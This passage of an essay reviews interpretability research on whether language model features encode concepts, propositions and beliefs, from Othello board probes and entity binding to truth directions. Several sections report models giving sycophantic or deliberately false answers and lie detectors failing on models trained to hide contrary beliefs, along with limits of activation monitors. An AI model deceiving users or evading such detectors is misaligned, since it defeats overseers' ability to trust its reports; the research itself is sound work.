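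The feature might stand for the proposition "there is an error here", or it might only apply the concept of an error to the current text. The feature is active on a particular token, and that token's position could supply the "here", much as the speaker's location completes "It's raining". The result can be true or false. It was true of "rihgt" and false when the researchers increased the feature's activity on correct code.

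Any concept feature would pass this test, though. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could equally stand for "this is about the Golden Gate Bridge". For the distinction between concepts and propositions to be useful here, a feature for "there is an error here" should depend on whether the code contains an error, not on whether errors are the topic. It should be active on a bug that nobody has mentioned and inactive on correct code with the comment "this used to crash", while a feature for the concept of error should be active on both. The tests above don't include correct code with a comment about an error.

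Chalmers's example of a possible proposition is a feature said to encode that some code is unsafe. But Templeton and colleagues report that similar features, for security vulnerabilities, can be active on abstract discussions of vulnerabilities as well as on vulnerable code. An abstract discussion doesn't claim that any particular code is unsafe, so a feature that responds to both is more like a concept.

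The steering results slightly favour reading the feature as a proposition. We learn little from raising the feature, because a model pushed to write about errors during a Python session would naturally write an error message. We learn more from lowering it. Sonnet then predicted the number that working code would have returned, rather than just avoiding the subject of errors, so the later layers seem to use this feature to determine whether the code runs. The feature is probably best described as a predicate, "is faulty", that gets its subject from its position in the text. It doesn't stand for anything as specific as "the variable 'rihgt' is undefined".

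### Too many propositions for one feature each

The code error feature can serve for every program because it leaves its subject to the context. Propositions that name their subject are far more numerous. Suppose a model knows 10,000 names and 200 countries. There are then 2 million propositions of the form "Greg lives in Italy". Add sixteen other relations between people and countries, such as being born in one or working in one, and the total is

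$$17\times 10{,}000\times 200 = 34{,}000{,}000$$

The largest Sonnet dictionary has 33,554,432 latents, too few to give each of these propositions its own. Only about 11.7 million of those latents were in use, and the propositions formed with just six of the relations would outnumber them. If the model builds the propositions from parts, it needs only 10,217 concepts (the names, countries and relations) and some way of joining them.

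This argument applies to the dictionary, and superposition might give the network itself room for more features. It also doesn't rule out features for a few very common propositions. A stronger reason to expect models to build propositions from parts is that they can understand new combinations. The training data can't have paired every name with every country, yet a model that reads for the first time that a certain person lives in a certain country can say where that person lives. If the model needed a feature for that exact proposition, training would have had to create the feature without any example of the proposition. Chalmers thinks it out of the question that every proposition has its own feature. He expects models to combine representations of concepts, such as *Australia* and *hot*, to represent "Australia is hot".

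### Board squares in Othello

A network can have a separate direction for each proposition when there are few of them. An Othello board has 64 squares, and each is empty or holds a black or a white disc, so 192 simple propositions are enough to describe any position. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A record of the game lists only the squares played, so working out a disc's colour means following every change since it was placed.

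In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million such records, made up of random legal moves. They gave it neither a board nor the rules. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they trained another copy without any games that opened on square C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time on sequences that weren't in its training data.

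They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activation at the latest move. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than their 27–29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% after the seventh of the network's eight layers, compared with 26% on the untrained network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found out why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to that player and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ when it is black's turn and $-1$ when it is white's. If $c$ is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, then

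$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can add quantities but can't multiply them, so it can read whether a disc belongs to the player to move ($m$) but not the disc's colour ($c$). The direction for square E6 therefore stands for something like "the player to move has a disc on E6" rather than "there is a black disc on E6". The more complex probes read the colours accurately, but their success didn't show which proposition the network encodes.

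To find out whether the network uses its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed one square. In their example, the probe reads E6 as white, and they want the network to treat it as black. They adjust the activation $x$ in small steps until the probe reads the altered board, $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x),\,B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Changing one layer isn't enough, because later layers bring in information about the old board from earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the change at every later layer. The network's predicted legal moves then changed to match a board with a black disc on E6. The 2023 study got similar control just by adding and subtracting vectors.

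These directions are better candidates for propositions than the code error feature, because the subject, E6, is part of what each stands for, and only the moment in the game comes from context. Each can also be false. After the intervention, the network's internal state is wrong about E6, and its moves are wrong in the way one would expect.

Sparse autoencoders find some of these propositions. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes latents in chess and Othello networks that track whether a certain piece is on a certain square, but many other latents reflect only surface properties of the move list. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an attempt in which autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board.

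Cao and colleagues looked for a proposition about moves. Their linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move is on an occupied square, traps nothing, or is out of turn. "This move is illegal" is the same kind of proposition as "there is an error here", with the move as its subject. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing the internal state the probes read changes what the network does.

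A result by Vafa and colleagues should make us cautious about probes for the board. A version of the network trained on real championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. So accurate probes for all the squares wouldn't show that the network consistently bases its moves on the board.

### Which name goes with which country?

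Researchers have also probed language models for propositions about small worlds described in text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used stories about beakers of coloured liquid and about objects in rooms, and probed for propositions such as "the chest contains a key". Chalmers objects that standard probes like these need separate training for each proposition and don't use the proposition's parts, so they can't reveal a proposition that nobody thought to look for.

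A method that uses the parts has to work out which of them go together, as with the closed bridge and the open Eiffel Tower. This is called the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how the model itself keeps track of which parts go together. They gave Meta's LLaMA-30B short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and then asked which city each person lives in.

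Their hypothesis is that the model attaches a matching pair of marks to "Alice" and "France" and a different pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country whose mark matches hers. The marks work like cloakroom tickets, which show that a coat belongs to someone but give no information about the coat or the person. In symbols, the activations for name $e$ and country $a$ in pair $k$ are

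$$Z_{\text{name}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{\text{country}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where the $f$ vectors carry the content and the $b$ vectors are the marks.

Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the activation at "France" with one from the same place in another text. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still gave Bangkok for Bob, so the activation at each country carries the information about that country. To isolate the marks, they averaged the difference between second and first countries over many texts, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their marks, and the model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. They did the same for names. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the original text:

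| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' marks | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' marks | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both restores the original pairs, as the hypothesis predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Blends of marks also work as marks, unless two are so similar that the model confuses them. Marks from a different task work too, though less well. With three people in the text, accuracy was 0.88 with marks from other texts about capitals, 0.80 with marks from a task about fruit and 0.71 with marks from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 0.33 for guessing. A mark therefore doesn't seem to carry any information about living somewhere.

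In these texts, then, no single feature stands for "Alice lives in France". The content is spread over two tokens, and the marks link them. A mark on its own isn't a concept and can't be true or false, so marks may be examples of activity that is useful without representing anything.

Models also have other ways of binding. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model used a different mechanism on one question-answering task. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that retrieval by order works well for things mentioned near the beginning or end of a text but is unreliable for things in the middle. For those, the models rely more on two other mechanisms, one that looks something up through the thing it is paired with and one that points to it directly.

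### Reading "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these marks to build propositions out of concepts. They studied Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 with 40 layers. Suppose the text is "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." Their method works as follows:

1. A name probe finds the names. It has one vector for each name on a list and multiplies the activation at each token (from layer 20) by all of them. The name with the highest product wins, unless every product is below a threshold, in which case the probe reports no name. Here it finds Greg and Laura.
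2. A country probe finds Italy and Peru in the same way.
3. For each country, the method computes how well its mark matches each name's mark.
4. It pairs each country with the best-matching name, so Italy goes with Greg.
5. It adds the relation. Countries occur only in "lives in" propositions in these texts, so the result is LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The score in step 3 uses the activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ at the two tokens, from layer 15:

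$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

$U$ keeps only the part of each activation that lies in the binding subspace, the small set of directions that contains the marks, and $S$ gives more weight to the directions that matter most. Suppose this leaves two numbers for each token: (2, 1) for Greg, (−2, 1) for Laura, (3, 0) for Italy and (−3, 1) for Peru. To score a country with a person, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. Italy scores 6 with Greg and −6 with Laura, and Peru scores −5 with Greg and 7 with Laura.

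To find the subspace, the researchers first moved the two names' marks to their midpoint and did the same for the countries. The model could then only guess who lived where. They asked which pairs of nudges, $x$ to the names and $y$ to the countries, would make the right answer more probable again. If $F(x,y)$ is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix of second derivatives

$$H = \nabla_x\nabla_y F(x,y)$$

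shows which directions for names match which directions for countries. The strongest 50 dimensions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap people's countries. They also worked in texts about three people, although the researchers had found them using only two.

Each test text gave the country, job and favourite food of two people, six propositions in all. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the probes with asking the model directly. In the table, "all correct" is the share of texts for which a method gave exactly the right six propositions. "Overlap" is the number of correct propositions divided by the number that appear in either the method's list or the right one. A method that lists five correct propositions and one wrong one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

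| Test | Probes: all correct | Asking: all correct | Probes: overlap | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish, with a model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

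When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap for template sentences fell to 0.33, so finding the concepts without their marks isn't enough.

Feng and colleagues conclude that models often keep an accurate record of a text even when their answers are false. The result for "Always answer the opposite" isn't very surprising, because a model has to work out the right answer to give the opposite one. The retrained model is more interesting, although its probes were also less accurate than before. This doesn't settle whether such a record amounts to a belief, and the same question remains for directions that separate true statements from false ones.

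The probes also made mistakes that seem to come from the model. When a text stated people's genders and jobs and these went against stereotypes, the model's answers were less accurate. The probes' accuracy also fell, but by less. If the activation for "CEO" matches "male" in a text where the CEO is a woman, the model has bound "CEO" to the wrong gender and represents a false proposition.

### Fillers and roles

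Marks that pair things up are enough for "Greg lives in Italy", because a country can't live in a person. For "cats chase dogs", a model also has to represent which animals do the chasing. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks represent such a sentence as fillers in roles, with cats in the role of subject and dogs in the role of object. The mathematics comes from Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations of 1990. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a grid of numbers for each pair, and the grids are then added together.

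For a small example, let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb. Adding the vectors for cats and dogs gives (4, 3) whoever is chasing whom. Combining them with their roles first gives different results:

$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

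The first column contains the subject and the second contains the object. In a real network the columns wouldn't be so tidy, so McCoy and colleagues allow a further transformation, with weights $W$ and an offset $b$, that stretches and rotates the result:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ is its role, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication that makes the grid. They fitted this equation to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the equation's output, and checked whether the network still behaved the same. They report that behaviour changed little, if at all, and that they found this kind of structure in all seven large language models they studied. They could also edit the structure to move "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as though it had read "the doctor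 helped the clever lawyer".

A close fit isn't conclusive by itself. With enough dimensions, the equation can assign any vector to each pair of filler and role, so it could also fit a network that had learned each pair separately. The better evidence is that the equation also works for pairs it wasn't fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

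Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that this structure explains why sparse autoencoders find interpretable features. They used sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and constructed autoencoders from the fitted equation. These did about as well as autoencoders trained in the usual way. The connection is easy to see if we multiply out the equation:

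$$h = \sum_i W(f_i\otimes r_i) + b$$

This is a sum of fixed vectors and an offset, which is also how an autoencoder's decoder reconstructs an activation. Each latent could therefore stand for one filler in one role. Then 159 latents (77 for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs) could cover up to 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 propositions.

A latent for "chef as object" would represent a concept in a role, which Chalmers's list doesn't include. It would be narrower than the plain concept of a chef, since it would be inactive when the chef is the subject, and it would fall short of a proposition, since it leaves out who does what to the chef. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models store each pair of concept and role as a separate unit, because there would be so many pairs. If they are right, the network builds the pairs as it needs them, and the autoencoder assigns latents to the results.

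Zhang and McCoy's equation also fits language models less closely than it fits models built to represent whole sentences. It explains over 90% of the variance in the sentence models, but possibly as little as 60% in the language models. Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves, and all their sentences have the same structure.

### What these methods cannot yet read

Propositional probes don't solve the problem of telling "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Feng and colleagues' method assigns every country it finds to a person and assumes that the person lives there. "Greg has never been to Italy" would therefore probably produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy), as would "If Greg lived in Italy, he would be happier". To avoid this, the probes would also have to decode the relation, the "never" and the "if" from the model's activations.

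The probes also work only with fixed lists of 14 to 60 items. Chalmers suggests using sparse autoencoders to supply the concepts and binding probes to join them, which could make the method more open-ended. But binding scores are already noisy with three people and don't clearly separate the second from the third.

Propositions whose truth changes over the course of a text are even harder to match to a single feature. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about the contents of seven boxes and found that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't keep a consistent record of all the boxes at the final token. The Othello network, by contrast, has the whole board available at its latest move. A monitor that read a language model's activations at only one token could therefore miss facts that the model can still work out from earlier tokens.

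Binding concerns what a model has just read, but a model also stores facts from training in its weights. Chalmers discusses 2022 experiments in which Meng and colleagues located activations that matter for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they changed the weights around that point, the model answered "Rome" and advised people to fly there to see the tower. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who thinks the tower is in Rome should be able to complete both sentences, so the edit may have changed a one-way link between phrases rather than a proposition.

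These methods also do not show what attitude a model has to a proposition. The probes recover what a text states, and researchers can train them because they know which statements are true in the small worlds they invented. Researchers have no comparable labels for a model's goals or its degrees of confidence.

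## Is a direction that separates true from false statements a belief?

Suppose a model represents the proposition that it will rain this afternoon. It might treat this as true, try to bring it about, or only be working out what would follow from it. The content is the same in each case, but the attitude and the behaviour that goes with it are different. People who believe it will rain take an umbrella. People who want rain, or who suppose it will rain to work out whether a match could go ahead, have no reason to take one unless they also believe it will come.

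The best-studied candidate for a feature that corresponds to an attitude is a truth direction, along which activations for true statements lie towards one end and those for false statements towards the other. If a model used this difference to generate text, a statement's position along the direction would look a lot like belief or disbelief.

### Stored facts and active judgements

A belief can be stored without being active, as a person's belief about Paris is during sleep. Chalmers suggests the word "judgement" for a currently active belief-like state, such as the thought that France has won more medals than Australia. A model's stored beliefs would be in its weights, but a truth direction is found in its activations, so the direction can only show judgements.

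Meng and colleagues' experiments on the location of the Eiffel Tower illustrate the difference. To decide which weights to edit, they ran GPT-J on "The Eiffel Tower is in" while corrupting the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations in different places to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Restoring the last token's final layer did, as expected, because the output is computed directly from it. The next most important activations were in a middle layer, where Meng and colleagues made the edit that changed the model's answer to Rome.

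The model's weights stay the same whatever it is processing, but the activations that restore the answer "Paris" come from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. While the model writes about baking bread, it could therefore have the fact stored in its weights without any feature for it in its activations. The experiments make this plausible but don't test it, because they look only for activations that restore an answer.

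They are also limited as evidence about beliefs. The edited model fails on the reversed question about Rome's tower, and Chalmers notes that the method handles "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately, as though it found links between words more than between concepts. Because the method identifies a fact by its effect on one answer, it can't distinguish a belief from a habit of completing a phrase.

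### The first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", about half of them true. They ran each statement through Meta's model OPT-6.7b and trained the probe, a small neural network, to predict from the model's activations whether the statement was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA-30B and an extra set of statements about capital cities. Their probes were right 69–97% of the time, depending on the topic and layer.

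Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. The training loss for each pair was

$$\mathcal{L} = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method can be used even on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. But many properties other than truth also belong to exactly one member of each pair, and a probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a statement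 would achieve nearly as low a loss.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark added a causal test in 2023. They computed the difference-in-means direction between simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then asked a model whether a statement was true or false, and shifted its activations along this direction as it computed its answer. The model began to label false statements true and true ones false. This shows the model uses the direction, or something close to it, for this task. But the model only had to answer "True" or "False", so the test can't show whether the direction affects anything beyond that answer.

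### Why a "not" broke the probes

Azaria and Mitchell's data contained very few negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore tested their own probes on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for layer 56 of LLaMA-30B's 60 layers:

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations from the other topic |
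|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Companies | 77% | 46% | 63% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the probes got many negated statements backwards. If they had ignored the word "not", they would have been right about 18% of the time on scientific facts, because they would have correctly classified only the negations of statements they had originally misclassified. They were actually right 37% of the time, so the negation seems to have had some effect, but too little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlates with truth in the training data.

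*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation that keeps a general truth direction. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is an average activation, $\mathbf{t}_G$ is the general truth direction, and $\mathbf{t}_P$ is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement contains "not". In affirmative statements, truth moves the activation along $\mathbf{t}_G+\mathbf{t}_P$, so a probe trained only on these will find that sum. In negated statements, truth moves the activation along $\mathbf{t}_G-\mathbf{t}_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, the dot product of the sum and the difference is

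$$\lVert\mathbf{t}_G\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf{t}_P\rVert^2$$

This is negative when $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer, and the probe then labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions. Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tracks these directions through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $\mathbf{t}_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and $\mathbf{t}_G$ about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers $\mathbf{t}_G$ dominated. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified negated ones backwards in layers 4–10 but classified them well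 from the middle layers on.

So probes can handle negation, at least for simple facts. Depth can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last few layers of a larger model. Their more varied topics, more complicated probes or older model could also have contributed.

### From cities to sums and sycophantic lies

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is again guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher. A probe trained on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a certain country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about their truth, but along a different direction. True and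 false sums with two or three operations were also hard to separate.

Even the wording of the prompt mattered. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, probes trained without the question did much worse in some layers. The truth direction also became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. This is weaker evidence, because *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that the angle between two directions, as measured by the ordinary cosine, is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. A cosine that gives more weight to the dimensions in which activations vary most predicted transfer almost perfectly.

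Ying and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and judgements about right and wrong. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. The second used the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the researchers labelled *true* statements as lies because they went against the request. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1, so the probes tracked neither reliably.

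A probe trained on all the data did well on all of it. Ying and colleagues infer that general and specialised truth directions both exist. However, the general probe can't be tracking literal truth, because it learned to classify the true statements in the "dishonest person" data as lies. It may be closer to detecting whether the model is meeting the standard of honesty that applies in the situation.

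The general direction also worked poorly for steering the model towards correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most of the specialised directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 1.05 on average, while steering along the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can read, but that the model uses only the specialised ones.

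### Whose belief would it be?

A believer's judgements should change with the evidence, and Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can change how a truth probe classifies it. Other changes in the probe's classifications are harder to explain as learning from evidence.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used yes-or-no questions to find a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers, true and false answers swapped places along the direction. Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data prevented this swap. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. False answers about chakras were now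 classified as factual, but the direction still separated true from false answers about basic science. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The classification of the answers swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. The swings support this over a change of mind, since people don't usually change their minds every time they speak. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so a larger model doesn't necessarily have a more stable truth direction.

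When a model plays a character, a probe could in principle track either the character's beliefs or the assistant's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. In the hardest test, the same role-play instructions preceded both the assistant's true answer and the character's false one, so a probe couldn't distinguish the answers from the instructions alone. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed.

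To find out what the probes were following, the researchers separated truth from three things that usually accompany it:

- **Likelihood.** Examples with wrong answers, and a rule rewarding them, made a false answer more probable than the true one.
- **The character's belief.** The model played someone who privately believed a falsehood, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, without being told to say so.
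- **Following instructions.** When the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the false answer "[11]" had the right format and the true answer "(13)" did not.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and separated true answers from the characters' false ones better than the others did. This result suggests that information about the assistant's usual view can remain in the activations while the model speaks as someone else. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the probe would still work in the conversation about chakras.

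Researchers need to know what a model believes before they can say that it is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the model to lie, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and used their written reasoning to check that they held these beliefs. Detectors that used activations did much worse on these models. A language model that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that appear there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

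### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | How truth directions do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is usually right about things the model should know | Well on simple facts, poorly on longer counts and sums |
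| Coherence | A claim and its negation get opposite verdicts, and rewordings get the same one | Better on negation than in 2023, but the direction still changes with the prompt |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Well across five kinds of truth, poorly on sycophantic lies |
| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write | It can change "true or false" verdicts, with little evidence of wider effects |

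Accuracy comes first because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well. But accuracy isn't enough, because researchers can only test it on questions with settled answers, where they can't distinguish tracking truth from tracking expert agreement. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs, but researchers couldn't read them on a new subject.

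Use is the most important standard for distinguishing a belief from a correlate, but there is the least evidence that directions meet it. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with someone who is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we moved the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper. If its goal was instead to get the person wet, it should stop hiding the umbrella. A direction that passed such tests with many facts and goals would function as a belief, whereas one that only promotes the word "False" would fail them.

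The two philosophers considered adding a standard for stability over time but left the question open. The chakra conversation shows why stability matters, because a classification that reverses without new evidence is hard to treat as a belief of the model. It might still be a good guide to the character the model is playing.

### A belief, a mark or a summary of opinion

A truth direction can't be a belief by itself. The same direction is supposed to separate true from false statements about both hyenas and Paris, so the content has to come from the rest of the activation. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the model as tagging a sentence as true or false and then using the tag. On this view, the belief would be the content together with the tag and the model's use of them. The tag resembles the marks that link "Greg" to "Italy", except that the tag can be wrong.

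But the tag doesn't have to mean "true". Ying and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true within its fictional world, and probes trained on ordinary facts also worked on such statements. People who know Frodo is fictional don't believe he really carried the ring. A tag that applies to both facts and statements true only in fiction may mean something like "correct to say here", which would also help explain why it changes with the role the model is playing.

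The direction could also mean "generally accepted". Arithmetic gives some evidence against this reading. Few people have an opinion about whether 37 + 15 = 52, yet a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on such sums scored an average of 0.96 on factual statements about cities at one layer. The probe can't have learned popular opinion from the sums. It might have learned which answers are likely to appear in text, since correct sums are more predictable than incorrect ones. Von Klinski and colleagues' test shows that this is a real possibility. Popular misconceptions would make a better test, provided that the model answers questions about them correctly. If the direction marked the misconceptions as true, it would be tracking what most people think.

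### The objection that language models have no beliefs

This assumes that a language model could have beliefs. Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan have argued that it can't, or at least that we shouldn't say it does, because all it fundamentally does is predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people track the truth in some areas because doing so helped. Likewise, tracking the truth might help a model predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the sceptics' inference the redescription fallacy, and add that developers also train chatbots for purposes other than prediction. The reply shows that a model *could* have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether any do.

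Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we can tell that chatbots have beliefs without examining their internals, because chatbots plainly answer questions and answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they think that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence from models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. A model that changes its answer when someone rewords the question is a problem for both views.

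Chalmers doesn't think unreliability rules out belief altogether. He suggests that a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a false belief, while a model whose answers vary with the prompt may make different judgements at different times without having a stable belief. People can be in a similar in-between state about things they only half accept.

His main reply to the sceptics is that researchers can look for generalised attitudes instead, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70.

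This reply relies on a very undemanding notion of an attitude, but even a thermostat has a belief-like state that we can distinguish from its goal. Warming the sensor changes the belief-like state, so the heating switches off, whereas turning up the dial changes the goal, so the room gets warmer. A truth direction would count as belief-like in this generalised sense if changing a statement's position along it changed how the model pursues whatever goal it has, without changing the goal.

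## Can a feature be an emotion, a goal or a state of uncertainty?

A truth direction could at most show what a model accepts as true. People also fear things, aim for them and feel unsure about them. Chalmers imagines a log of a chess-playing system's attitudes. One entry is "Goal: I win this game of chess", and another records a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win.

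A feature that is a fear, a goal or a doubt should supply the attitude in such an entry, whereas a feature that is active whenever a text mentions fear only adds to the content. Chalmers thinks it isn't obvious that sparse autoencoders capture goals or probabilities, though he allows that some features might specify an attitude that the model then binds to a proposition.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

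The most detailed study of emotions is by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the character does, says and thinks.

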